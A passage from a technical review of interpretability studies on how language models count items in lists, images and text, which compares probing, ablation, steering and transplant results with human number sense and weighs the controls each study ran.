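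But 12 is also wrong. The lens gives 12 at this point for every length from 8 to 15, so the MLP replaces one fixed number with another. The correct answer, 10, is among the five highest-ranked tokens from layer 14 onward but never ranks first. A probe can find the count here, but there is no sign that the model was about to output it.

Venkatesh also tested the models without the MLP's usual output. In the 1B model, he replaced it with zeros. In the 3B model, he replaced the layer 26 MLP's output with its average over lists of different words.

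| Number of apples | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unmodified | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 MLP set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 MLP set to its average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the smaller model, the ablation corrects no wrong answers and makes the only right one wrong. The MLP affects the answer, but it isn't overwriting a correct one. The larger model fits the overwriting account much better. When the MLP's output is held at an average, the model's answers follow the length of the list, with three exact and three off by one. The average is the same for every list, so it can't be the source of that pattern. However, Venkatesh used only one prompt per length, and setting the same MLP to zero worked less well.

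The format of the list matters as well. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces, Llama-3.2-3B counts the ten apples correctly, and the layer 26 MLP now favours the right answer over the wrong one. No separator helps the 1B model, but it does count ten repeated 1s or 0s correctly. Its fixed 8 seems to be tied to lists of repeated words. (For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Venkatesh reports in one place that commas restore the right answer and in another that no separator does.)

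The quality of the count in the activations doesn't separate the models that fail from those that succeed. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B count the ten apples correctly, but their probe scores fall to 0.86 and 0.84 at the final layer. Llama-3.2-3B gets the answer wrong with a score of 0.93 at that layer.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar late change when models count how often a letter occurs in a word. The team tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts whose correct answer was 1, 2 or 3. Most models were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1 whatever the word, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

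Datta and colleagues examined about 100 wrong answers per model, tracking the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and the probability of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP widened it by 7.5 points, which was almost all of the late widening.

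Part of this result comes from the choice of prompts. When the model answers wrongly, its final score for that answer has to be higher than its score for the right one. Late layers might widen this gap just by making the model more confident in an earlier error. Activation patching gives more independent support. When one attention head in Qwen's last layer received activations from the prompt whose answer the patch was meant to restore, it made the answer worse.

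In letter counting, some of the count also seems to be lost before the late layers, so it isn't fully intact when it reaches the output stage. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe can read the number of letters with over 80% accuracy at the end of the word but under 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Datta and colleagues call this a moderate loss of information.

### Answer habits and a fix that does not transfer

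A late layer favours 8 in one model and 14 in another, which could reflect a habit that each model picked up in training. Such a habit could cause errors even with a perfect count. In the scores above, the right number leads its neighbours by only $a/2$, so a fixed bonus for 12 of more than $a/2$ would change the answer from 11 to 12. The weaker the count's effect on the logits, the smaller the bonus needs to be. Poor alignment and answer habits may therefore combine to cause errors.

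Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether the same fix works for models with similar error patterns. They used Qwen 32B, Qwen 14B and Gemma 27B, which all do worse on the odd lengths from 11 to 15. In eight near misses by Qwen 32B, they traced most of the push towards the wrong number to late MLPs. They then multiplied the output of one such MLP by −0.5, which removes its contribution and pushes half as far in the opposite direction. Doing this to the MLP in layer 52 fixed six of the eight errors.

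An early trial on eight of Gemma 27B's errors suggested a 69% success rate, but eight examples are too few for a reliable estimate, especially after a search for the best layer. The full test used about 100 errors per model on the odd lengths. The errors were repeatedly split in half, with the best of 16 late layers chosen on one half and tested on the other. Intervening at the chosen layer fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B.

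The fix also broke more of Qwen 32B's answers than it corrected, 182 compared with 84 across all the lists. When Ait Hou and colleagues raised the strength of the layer 52 MLP from zero to slightly above normal, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.5% on even lengths and fell from 65.3% to 58.1% on odd lengths. The MLP seems to push the answer towards even numbers. If it were overwriting a correct answer, weakening it should improve accuracy on both even and odd lengths.

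Steering fixed some errors in all three models, with similar harm to correct answers. Ait Hou and colleagues added the average activation for the true count and subtracted the average for the wrong answer. At best, this fixed 33% of the errors in Qwen 32B, 43% in Qwen 14B and 28% in Gemma. But when they steered Gemma on lists it had counted correctly, only 35% of its answers stayed correct. The method also requires knowing the true count in advance, so it isn't a practical fix.

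It is still unclear which models the MLP fix will help. Ait Hou and colleagues predicted that it would do almost nothing for Mistral Small 24B, based on the spread of the model's wrong answers, but it fixed 28% of the errors. Similar mistakes can evidently have different causes inside the network, and the researchers have not found a pattern in the answers that distinguishes those causes.

### The same gap in images and video

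Models that count in images and video show a similar gap between probes and answers. Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, used video clips of an exercise repeated 1 to 20 times. With 14 or more repetitions, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were off by 13.4 on average, and a linear probe on the final vector was off by only 3.5. On artificial clips that all lasted four seconds, the model's average error over all counts was 7.8 and the probe's was 0.6, so the probe wasn't simply reading the length of the clip. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, retrained only the output layer and improved accuracy on images of up to nine simple shapes by up to 21%. *Counting Circuits* (2026) argues that probe results on such simple images are unreliable evidence about the model, because a linear probe can count them with over 99% accuracy before the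 model has processed them. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, found that probes for the true count and probes for the model's answer read largely different directions in four image models. Steering from the model's answer towards the true count improved accuracy, but here too the researchers needed the true count to choose the direction. They also trained a detector to predict wrong answers from the activations, and asking the model again when the detector flagged an answer raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. The detector may be recognising images that are hard to count, so its success doesn't show that the error arose at the output.

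## The view that the count itself blurs as it grows

A model can lose a count at the output stage only if it has already formed one, and the evidence for such a loss comes mostly from lists of fewer than 20 items. On longer lists, the count itself may become less precise, so that by 60 items the activations for 60 and 61 overlap. Psychologists describe people's quick estimates of number in much the same way.

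### Approximate number in people

Someone who sees a few scattered dots too briefly to count them can usually tell two from three, but often confuses ten with eleven. The difference is one dot in both cases. Psychologists attribute these estimates to a "number sense" that people share with many animals, and they usually describe its precision with Weber's law. The law states that the spread of the estimates grows in proportion to the number:

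$$\sigma_n = w\,n.$$

The constant $w$ is the Weber fraction. If it is 0.15, estimates of 2 have a standard deviation of 0.3 and estimates of 10 have one of 1.5. A person comparing two such estimates would rank 2 and 3 correctly 97% of the time, but 10 and 11 only 67%. Ranking 20 and 30 would be as easy as ranking 2 and 3, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

The same law has a second form. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* describes a mental number line with logarithmic spacing, on which each number activates a bell-shaped region that overlaps its neighbours. The gap between 2 and 3 is 0.41, and the gap between 10 and 11 is 0.10. If all the regions have the same width, those for 10 and 11 overlap far more than those for 2 and 3. This model therefore predicts nearly the same mistakes as one in which the numbers are evenly spaced and the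 noise grows with the number.

Weber's law is only approximate even for people. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reanalysed well-known data from people estimating dots and rats pressing a lever a set number of times. In both datasets, the spread of responses grew more slowly than the number. In a third experiment, where people compared displays of dots, a spread proportional to $n^{0.85}$ fitted much better than one proportional to $n$. A model that departs slightly from the law may therefore still resemble a person.

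### What the same blur would do to a model's answers

Suppose that a model's internal estimate follows Weber's law and the model answers with the nearest whole number. The chance of an exact answer is then

$$P(\text{exact}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2wn}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It falls to one half at $n \approx 0.74/w$. The median capacity of 50 letters would require a Weber fraction of about 0.015, ten times finer than the 0.15 in the example above.

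Measured accuracy falls more steeply than this formula predicts. Under the formula, accuracy falls from 80% to 20% between $0.39/w$ and $1.97/w$, a fivefold increase in length. If Claude Fable 5 gives the exact count half the time at its capacity of 317 letters, it should drop below 80% at about 167 letters and below 20% only at about 844. Dai and Fan measured these drops at 313 and 345 letters. Even the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the most gradual drop of the ten models they rescanned, falls several times faster than the formula predicts.

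Simple noise also doesn't predict errors of exactly 100 or repeated guesses of the same round number. It would make 12 items slightly harder to count than 11, but some models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested do far better on 12. So a steadily growing blur can't be the only cause of the failures. Either precision worsens suddenly near some length, or the model switches to another way of answering once it can no longer tell neighbouring counts apart.

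### The spacing of neighbouring counts

In *Count Me If You Can*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bai and Mehrotra report that the internal count blurs as it grows in two models with about 30 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for each count and compared the averages. Small counts form clean, well-separated paths, while large counts crowd together, spread into more dimensions and become unstable near the output. The averages for neighbouring high counts are three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts.

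That ratio alone doesn't show a sudden change, because on a logarithmic scale the gap between 5 and 6 is already 3.7 times the gap between 20 and 21, and 5.6 times the gap between 30 and 31. The evidence for a sudden change is that the crowding and extra dimensions appear together with the counting errors.

Hasani and colleagues found similar crowding in much shorter lists. They took the activations for one to nine items at layer 22 of Qwen2.5 7B and plotted them along the two directions in which they vary most. Higher counts lay closer together in the plot and had more similar vectors. The researchers call this pattern logarithm-like, but with only nine points it is hard to tell a logarithm from other curves that flatten out.

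In their CountScope transplants, when every fruit in the list was different, the fourth item gave the answer 4 with probability 0.69 and 5 with 0.27, as a blurred count would. But the ninth item gave 5 with probability 0.25, 9 with 0.12 and 8 with 0.09. By that point the model seems more likely to give a default number than a neighbour of the right one.

Whether crowded averages cause errors depends on how much individual activations scatter around them. For two neighbouring counts, the usual measure of separation along a given direction is

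$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{n+1} - \mu_n|}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_n$ is the average for count $n$ and $\sigma$ is the scatter. With $d' = 4$, the best dividing line puts 2% of activations on the wrong side. If the averages move four times closer and the scatter stays the same, $d'$ falls to 1 and the error rises to 31%. If the scatter also shrinks fourfold, nothing is lost. The three- to sixfold figure describes only the top of this fraction.

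One researcher has measured both parts separately for numbers that a model reads as digits. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences and found logarithmic spacing in the upper half of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), measured the scatter across the five sentences. Along the main direction of magnitude, the scatter shrank slightly as the numbers grew, in proportion to about $n^{-0.19}$ in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

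Cacioli's measurements fit a count that blurs as it grows, only a little more slowly than Weber's law predicts. Between 10 and 100, the gap to the next number shrinks almost tenfold while the scatter shrinks by a factor of only about 1.5, so $d'$ falls about sixfold. Cacioli concludes that the models share the spacing of biological number systems but not their noise. However, Weber's law requires noise to grow with the number only on an evenly spaced scale, and constant noise is enough on a logarithmic one.

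These findings may have little bearing on counting, because a numeral gives its value directly and differences between five sentences reflect context more than random error. Logarithmic spacing also didn't guarantee human-like comparisons. Llama needed a difference of about 20% to identify the larger of two quantities, which is in the human range, but Mistral showed no comparable pattern. Crowding in a late layer may not determine the answer, either. When Cacioli changed the activations along the magnitude direction, the effect on the comparison was 4.1 times that of random changes in early layers but only 1.2 times in later ones, where the spacing is most clearly logarithmic.

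### Readings past the capacity limit

Dai and Fan tracked the count past the point where models stop reporting it correctly. They fitted linear probes at the last prompt token in six open models, using only lengths within each model's capacity. On held-out lengths in that range, the typical error was between 0.2 and 3.2 items, and it grew two- to sixfold from the earliest layer probed to the last. The errors also changed slowly with length, so a probe that read too high at one length nearly always read too high at the next. Dai and Fan compare this to an analog accumulator, a device that stores a total as a continuous level, like water in a tank.

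At most of the layers tested, the typical error exceeded half an item even in the middle of the range, which is too large for rounding to give the exact count reliably. The models usually gave the exact count anyway, so they must have had more precise information than a single straight direction at those layers provides.

The probes were then applied to lists up to 1.2 times as long as the model's capacity. Within capacity, each extra letter raises the reading by about one. Beyond it, the reading in the earliest layer rose by 0.32 to 0.51 per letter in five models. In gpt-oss-20b it rose by only 0.06, although the reading in the next layer probed rose by 0.29. In the last layer, the reading fell in all six models, by 0.33 to 1.69 per letter.

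With a slope of 0.4, the reading from the activations can still show which of two lists is clearly longer, but it can't reliably show whether a list has 60 letters or 61. Suppose the reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If two lists differ by one letter, their average readings differ by 0.4, and the longer list gets the higher reading only 61% of the time. If they differ by ten letters, it does so 99.8% of the time.

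For lists up to 1.25 times capacity, no probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time. Some models did much better than their probes. Llama 3.3 70B answered within one of the true count on 88% of these lists, while its best probe came that close on 31%. A slightly blurred count would produce near misses like these. But Gemma 4 26B was within one on only 26%, so this description doesn't fit every model.

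The probe may also exaggerate the loss, since a probe can fail outside the range of its training data even if the activations still encode the number. A blurred count should level off as the list grows rather than fall. The last-layer vector determines the answer, so the fall at that layer may reflect a switch to a smaller default number rather than the state of the count.

Another of Dai and Fan's tests suggests that the count becomes easier to disturb. In Gemma 4 26B, random shifts at the item positions served as a control within the model's capacity, but beyond that capacity they strongly changed the answer. Closely packed counts would have this effect, because a small shift would move the activation past several neighbouring counts, but so would any other unstable state.

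The model also seems to convert the count from a smooth quantity into digits before it answers. In the earliest layers, classifiers trained to read the count's last digit gave a neighbouring digit 27% to 79% of the time, as expected of a smooth quantity. In the second half of the network, they read the right last digit 61% to 85% of the time in three of the models. An error at that later stage can be far from the true count, because a wrong tens digit changes it by at least ten. This would explain how a smooth internal count could lead to some of the odd errors, though Dai and Fan could not change the answer by editing the repeating pattern that tracks the last digit.

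### A curve instead of a line

The most detailed description of an approximate count comes from research on predicting line breaks, which models do constantly in training. In text with a fixed line width, a model can predict the next line break only if it tracks how many characters the current line already has. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this for lines of up to 150 characters.

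The average activations for the 150 character counts form a twisting curve, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Six directions capture 95% of the variance in these averages. If the counts lay along a straight line, either the vectors for high counts would have to be enormous or the gaps between neighbours would be tiny. The model also rescales its vectors as it processes them, so their direction matters more than their length. The directions to points on a line span at most 180 degrees, or about 1.2 degrees per character. A curve that twists through six dimensions can hold neighbours further apart without making the vectors longer.

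Even so, the count is approximate. Classifiers trained to identify the correct count among the 150 values are off by about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features (components of the activations) that each respond to a particular range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. These ranges widen as the count grows, which they note is also true of biological number perception. The imprecision starts in the model's first attention heads, which estimate the total from the number of tokens and an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short words.

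The model uses this estimate. Removing the six directions made its predictions much worse only where a line break came next. In one example, replacing the part of the activations in those directions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The model can also sharpen its estimate later, so an imprecise count at one layer does not make the final answer equally imprecise. Several attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads together distinguish them.

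T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) partly replicates the result on 1,000 web documents with lines of 150 characters. The highest $R^2$ is 0.791 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.852 in Qwen3-8B and 0.868 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.363 in the much older GPT-2. If all positions in a line are equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.791 means a typical error of about 20 characters. The stronger models also show smooth, ordered curves and features that peak at particular positions. But their signals are strongest somewhat later in the network than in Claude, and T-Tech did not alter the activations to test whether the models use these signals.

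It is not yet clear whether these findings apply to lists of identical items. Line breaks are common in training text, and a model can predict them even if its count is slightly off, but training text rarely requires the exact length of a run of the letter "a".

### Estimates when counting is forbidden

People who have to estimate without counting usually get close to the right number. Hou and colleagues tried to put language models in the same situation. They prompted five large models to count openly with numbers or markers, to count only "in your mind", or not to count at all. The tasks included counting the items in a list and writing a list of a given length, with round-number targets from 10 to 100. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the target.

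| Model | Open counting | Silent counting | Counting forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| Qwen 32B (QwQ) | 138 | 90 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 103 | 132 |

The three proprietary models stay fairly close to the target, unlike the two open ones. An answer that is too low can't be off by more than 100% of the target, so Llama's average error of 132% means it sometimes gave more than twice the right number. Hou and colleagues found that Llama tended to overshoot when it wrote lists and undershoot when it counted them.

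Telling a model not to count may not change much inside it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer and could have counted during that reasoning despite the instruction. GPT-4.1 does not reason first, so its 8% is the best evidence of a reasonable estimate, although the round targets may have helped. Errors grew with the target, as Weber's law predicts, but a running count that sometimes skips an item would also produce larger errors for larger targets.

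Hou and colleagues also recorded last-layer activations in Llama 3.3 70B while it wrote "apple" repeatedly. The activations changed along nearly the same smooth path whether the prompt allowed or forbade silent counting, which suggests that the model did much the same thing in both cases. In the neurons that best tracked the number of words written, activity varied more between trials after about 40 words. This is a direct sign of growing noise, but the task was to write a list, where the model has to stop at the right point, rather than to read one.

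### Telling a blurred count from a failed readout

The two views overlap. Under both, a probe should still recover the rough size of a list after the model's answers have gone wrong, and some damage may occur in the last layers. Bai and Mehrotra combine the two views. In their models, the count stays linearly recoverable when the answer is wrong, and suppressing late MLP blocks raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low counts. If accuracy improved because the model read the count better, rather than because the answers it tends to give changed, a fairly precise count must have reached those blocks.

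The views differ on whether the model retains the exact number. On short lists, Ait Hou and colleagues' probes usually recovered it even when the model answered wrongly, so a blurred count is an unlikely cause of those errors. Dai and Fan's probes almost never recovered it just past a model's capacity, usually on much longer lists. Both results could be right if models fail at the output on short lists and earlier on long ones. But Ait Hou and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same range of lengths, while Dai and Fan's had to extrapolate.

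A fairer comparison would train a decoder on lists past the capacity limit and test it on new lists of the same lengths. The decoder should read only the vector at the answer position, since one with access to every item might do the counting itself. If it gives 60 for a list of 60 items when the model answers 58, the error arises in the output stage. If the count is blurred, the decoder should confuse 60 with 61 about as often as the model does, and on the same prompts. The decoder would also have to handle a count stored on a curve, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dai and Fan already have suitable prompts, with eight different items and two separators at every length up to 1.25 times capacity, so much of this test would only require fitting new decoders.

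## Whether a successful probe shows that the model has and uses a count

A successful probe is evidence of counting only if the number it predicts is a count, not just something that rises with the count, and the model's answer depends on that number. Suppose a probe predicts 60 for every list of 60 items, even when the model answers 58. The 60 might be the length of the list, which equals the count in this case, and the model might never use it.

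### When the count equals the length

Venkatesh fits each probe to 13 repeated-word prompts, which have the same wording and differ only in the number of repeats, from 3 to 15. The count always equals the length of the list, and it rises in step with the position of the last token. Anything in the network that changes steadily with the amount of text will predict the count, the length and the position equally well. The 520 lists of common words that Ait Hou and colleagues use have the same problem, because the task is to give the length of the list.

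At the embedding layer of Llama-3.2-1B, before any attention, Venkatesh's probe has an $R^2$ of −0.17. From the first layer onward it is above 0.99, which he takes as a sign that the count emerges through the network's computation. The low score is exactly what a probe with no information would get. All 13 prompts end in the same token, so the 13 vectors are identical, and the probe can only guess the average of the other 12 lengths. For a list of 15, that guess is 8.5, while the average of all 13 lengths is 9. The error is therefore 6.5 instead of 6, which is larger by a factor of 13/12. The factor is the same at every length, so

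$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{13}{12}\right)^2 = -0.17.$$

The high score doesn't require much computation either. Suppose one attention head spreads its weight evenly over the $n$ apples and 40 other tokens. The share that falls on the apples is $n/(n+40)$, which rises from 0.07 to 0.27 as $n$ goes from 3 to 15. The rise is nearly linear, so a linear fit predicts the left-out lengths with an $R^2$ of 0.993. But this share is a proportion, and it tracks the count here because the rest of the prompt never changes.

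Venkatesh also fitted probes to lists in which every word was different. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' average error was 0.09 to 0.25 items for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words. Yet the model counts ten different words correctly and ten apples incorrectly. He concludes that the count is cleaner where the model fails, which would rule out a failure to encode the count as the cause of its mistakes. A simpler explanation for the gap in probe error is that lists of apples differ only in length, while lists of different words also differ in their words, which adds noise to the probe's input.

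His list of nine apples and one banana could separate count from length, because a probe for the apple count should give 9 and a probe for length should give 10. But he fitted probes only to the other two kinds of list. The models' answers suggest the distinction matters. Qwen2.5-3B answers 10 for the nine apples, as if it had counted every word, yet answers 0 when all ten words are bananas.

### An average can contain a count that no token holds

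Garcia averages the vectors at every mention of the counted animal, and a probe on that average already reaches an $R^2$ of 0.977 at layer 0 of Qwen3-8B, the first layer in Garcia's numbering. The averaging may account for most of the probe's success, since layer 0 would be remarkably early for the model to have finished counting.

Suppose that the network has only noticed whether a mention of "cat" is the first one. The first mention then has some vector $e$ and all later ones have another vector $r$. With $c$ mentions, the average is

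$$\frac{e + (c-1)\,r}{c} = r + \frac{e-r}{c}.$$

The average therefore varies with $1/c$, although each position in the network distinguishes only "first" from "not first", which is much simpler than counting to 12. The researcher introduced the $c$ by dividing by the number of mentions. In the main benchmark, Garcia uses the counts 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 equally often, and a straight-line fit to $1/c$ over these counts gives an $R^2$ of 0.61. If the network can also tell the second and third mentions apart from the rest, the best linear fit reaches 0.92.

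The probe is also less precise than its $R^2$ of 0.977 suggests, with a typical error of about 0.6 items across those six counts. On the easy prompts, which have counts of 1 to 3, $R^2$ drops to 0.664, mostly because an error of that size lowers $R^2$ more when the range is narrower.

Garcia's probes at the last token are better evidence because they avoid the averaging problem. A probe fitted at layer 2 gave the exact count on 96% of test prompts after rounding. The prompts combine every count with three levels of distractors, four passage lengths and three spacings, so passage length doesn't predict the count. Precision improves over the first layers. When Garcia forced the model to output a probe's number, the answers were right 65.6% of the time with a probe from layer 0 and always right with probes from layer 2 onward.

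### Shortcuts in the words themselves

Even when length can't predict the answer, other properties of the input may. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, November 2026), a study of spelling, shows how hard it is to remove all such properties. The researchers fitted probes to 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of the tasks was to count how often a given letter occurs in a word. They compared each probe with a word-only baseline, the best of several simple predictors that use the word and the letter but nothing from the network.

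With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes beat this baseline in only 2 of the 16 models. This was because Acharya and colleagues had sampled words equally from each count to get enough high counts, and a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word. Word length alone therefore predicted 44% of the counts, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count.

They then used equal numbers of words for every combination of length and count, so length could no longer predict the count. The baseline still got 61% right. About half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about the letter "e", so the letter alone predicted 46% of the answers. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted 59%, because a letter in a word without repeats can occur only once.

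In the final version, every word has exactly two more letters than distinct letters, and knowing which letter is being counted no longer helps predict the count. "Letter" and "degree" would both qualify, since each has six letters, four of them distinct, but "e" occurs twice in the first and three times in the second. The baseline fell to 40%, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points. Without worked examples, they beat it in all 16.

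These models do have some information about letter counts beyond the obvious shortcuts, but the original test could not have shown it. On a homogeneous list, the same kind of baseline would always be right because the length of the list is the answer, so no probe could beat it, however well the model counts.

Acharya and colleagues also tested whether the information depends on the question by replacing the question with a neutral sentence that mentioned the word and the letter without asking for a count. About half of the signal above the baseline remained, so some of what a probe finds at the answer position is there whether or not the model has to count. The signal for the number of letters in a word depended more on the question. Probes could hardly detect this number at the word's own tokens, but at the answer position they beat the baseline by 38 points when the prompt asked for it.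 Only 15% to 16% of that signal remained without the question, which suggests that the models mostly work out a word's length on request.

### Varying the count and the length separately

Dai and Fan varied the number of times $k$ that a target item appears in a mixed list independently of the list's total length $L$. Across six open models, one set of probes predicted $k$ with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.99, and another predicted $L$ with an $R^2$ of 0.37 to 1.00. A probe that could detect only length would have failed to predict $k$, so the models represent something specific to the target item.

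The count and length probes also pointed in different directions, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.42 between them. Dai and Fan call these directions nearly orthogonal, which is fair for most of the range, but a cosine of 0.42 means an angle of only 65 degrees. Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence because random directions in such a large space are nearly orthogonal too. The probes' ability to predict $k$ when $L$ doesn't reveal it is stronger evidence.

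The prediction is rough. After rounding, it was within one of the true count on 43% to 86% of the mixed lists but exact on only 19% to 29%. A proportion could explain part of this, because a head that attends evenly to the list gives $k/L$, which tends to be higher when $k$ is higher. This explanation would fit the models with an $R^2$ near 0.70 better than those near 0.99.

Dai and Fan's probes for homogeneous lists didn't work on the mixed ones. If the probes had found a general count of the target item, they should have given $k$ there too. They may have learned the list's length instead, or the change of format may have moved the count to a different direction. Garcia's results give some evidence for the second possibility. Probes for the count were fitted to ordinary passages and to artificial ones, and the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.11. Either way, a high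 $R^2$ on lists of identical items is little evidence of how the model counts one kind of item among others.

### Lengths that the probe has not seen

Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether a probe still works on lists longer than those in its training data. They fitted a probe to 320 lists with 3 to 10 items and applied it to 200 lists with 11 to 15. Its average prediction was about 9.9 at each of the longer lengths, and it never predicted the right number. The result was the same at all four layers they show, from layer 4 to layer 63 of Qwen 2.5 32B.

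They also left out one length at a time and trained the probe on all the others. When the missing length was 11, 12, 13 or 14, the probe gave the right number more than 70% of the time.

Together, the two results imply that the vectors for neighbouring lengths must lie in order along a path that bends or flattens. If each item moved the vector by the same amount in a fixed direction without end, which is the simplest picture of an internal count, a probe trained on 3 to 10 would have continued to work at 11 and beyond. The vectors also cannot be unrelated to one another, because a probe could not then have placed a length it had never seen. Such a path is compatible with a real count, but also with a signal for length or position.

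The way Qwen writes numbers may explain part of the failure. At the answer position, it is about to produce a "1" for every length from 10 to 15. Among the shorter lists used for training, this is true only of those with 10 items. A probe could learn to recognise 10 by the coming "1" and would then predict about 10 for all the longer lists. This explanation is plausible for layer 63 but not for layer 4, which comes long before the model has settled on a token.

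A probe trained on all the lengths could give the right number for most lists of 11 to 15 items, so the activations contained information that the restricted probe missed. Dai and Fan's readings for counts beyond a model's capacity may have missed information in the same way.

### Changing the number that the probe reads

The second test is whether the model's answer depends on the quantity a probe finds. Dai and Fan edited the vector at the last prompt token so that the probe's reading matched a chosen value, an edit they call clamping. They tried values across each model's counting range, at four depths in each of the six models. If a model used this quantity, it should have answered 30 when given a list of 20 letters with the reading clamped to 30.

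The answer stayed the same in almost every case, even though the edits were not small. At the last layer of one model, moving the reading by 20 shifted the vector by 57% of the distance between real vectors for different counts. Adding multiples of the average change from one more item didn't work either. Only gpt-oss-120b reacted, at its two deepest layers, and there the extreme settings sometimes pushed the answer to one fixed number unrelated to the clamped value.

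Transplanting the whole vector from another list worked much better. With the transplant at the last layer, each of the six models gave the first token of the other list's answer in all 20 trials. They did so about as often when Dai and Fan transplanted the vector but restored the probe's original reading. When only the reading was transplanted, the models never gave that token. The reading accounts for 3% to 9% of the squared distance between the vectors for two counts, so leaving it out hardly changes the transplant. The comparison shows that this direction doesn't carry the answer, without identifying what does.

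A transplant at the last layer is bound to work because it copies the finished answer, so it is more useful to know how early a transplant starts to work. The table shows the depth, as a percentage of all layers, at which the transplant first carried at least 80% of the answers. It covers counting and two tasks in which the model only has to copy a number or look one up.

| Model | Counting (%) | Copying a number (%) | Looking up a number (%) |
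|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 75 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79 | 88 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 85 | 81 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 88 | 90 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93 | 83 | 87 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 94 | 83 | 75 |

The probes read the count most exactly at the shallowest layers tested, about a quarter of the way through the network, where the rounded reading matches the true count 69% to 96% of the time. Yet in the early layers, even replacing the entire vector at the last token changes the answer no more often than chance, so later layers must rebuild the answer from other positions in the prompt. The model evidently does not need the copy of the count that the probe reads best.

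Near the end of the network, the answer depends on the part of the vector that lies along the output head's columns for number tokens. Transplanting only this part produced the other list's answer in five of the six models, while transplanting everything else never did. Removing this part destroyed most answers, but removing the probe's direction destroyed none. Edits along those columns change the scores of the number tokens by definition, so Dai and Fan ran the same tests on copying and looking up numbers, and the results matched. This part of the vector carries whatever number the model is about to write, whether or not the model counted to get it.

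In another test that supports this, they moved the last-layer vector gradually from one count to another. If the vector encoded a quantity, the halfway point should have produced a number in between. Instead, the answer usually jumped straight from one number to the other. An in-between number became the most likely answer in only seven of the 79 pairs where one was possible, and never in four of the models.

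Ait Hou and colleagues had the same difficulty with the probe's direction. Setting the probe's reading to the true count didn't fix wrong answers, while adding the difference between the average activations for two counts fixed some of them. The geometry may explain the contrast. Suppose that one more item moves the activation by $v$, and the probe's weights $w$ satisfy $w \cdot v = 1$. The smallest edit that raises the reading by one has length

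$$\frac{1}{\|w\|} = \|v\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$. With a cosine of 0.1, the edit is only a tenth as long as the change that a real item makes. Later layers may depend on the other parts of $v$. The successful edits, on the other hand, added two, four or eight times the average difference between the true count and the wrong answer, so they went well beyond what separates real lists with those two counts. They show that the answer can be pushed along this direction, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally uses it.

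Models may still have a usable count even though these edits failed. Dai and Fan's shifts across the item positions showed that the answer partly follows a running quantity in three of the six models. The last token seems to be the wrong place to look for it, at least until the model has nearly formed its answer.

### Which controls the studies ran

Shuffling the labels is the usual check that a probe has not memorised its training data. Garcia refitted the probe with shuffled counts 200 times and got an average $R^2$ of −0.04, compared with 0.99 for the real counts. This makes overfitting very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a probe that only detects length, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the length.

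A control task is a stricter test. For example, the researcher gives every word an arbitrary number and labels each list with the number assigned to its last word. If a probe can learn these labels as well as it learns the counts, its success on the counts is weak evidence about what the model computes. Acharya and colleagues state that they ran no control with random labels. They also report that Datta and colleagues left control tasks out of their study of letter counting, reasoning that the way the data were built prevents memorisation.

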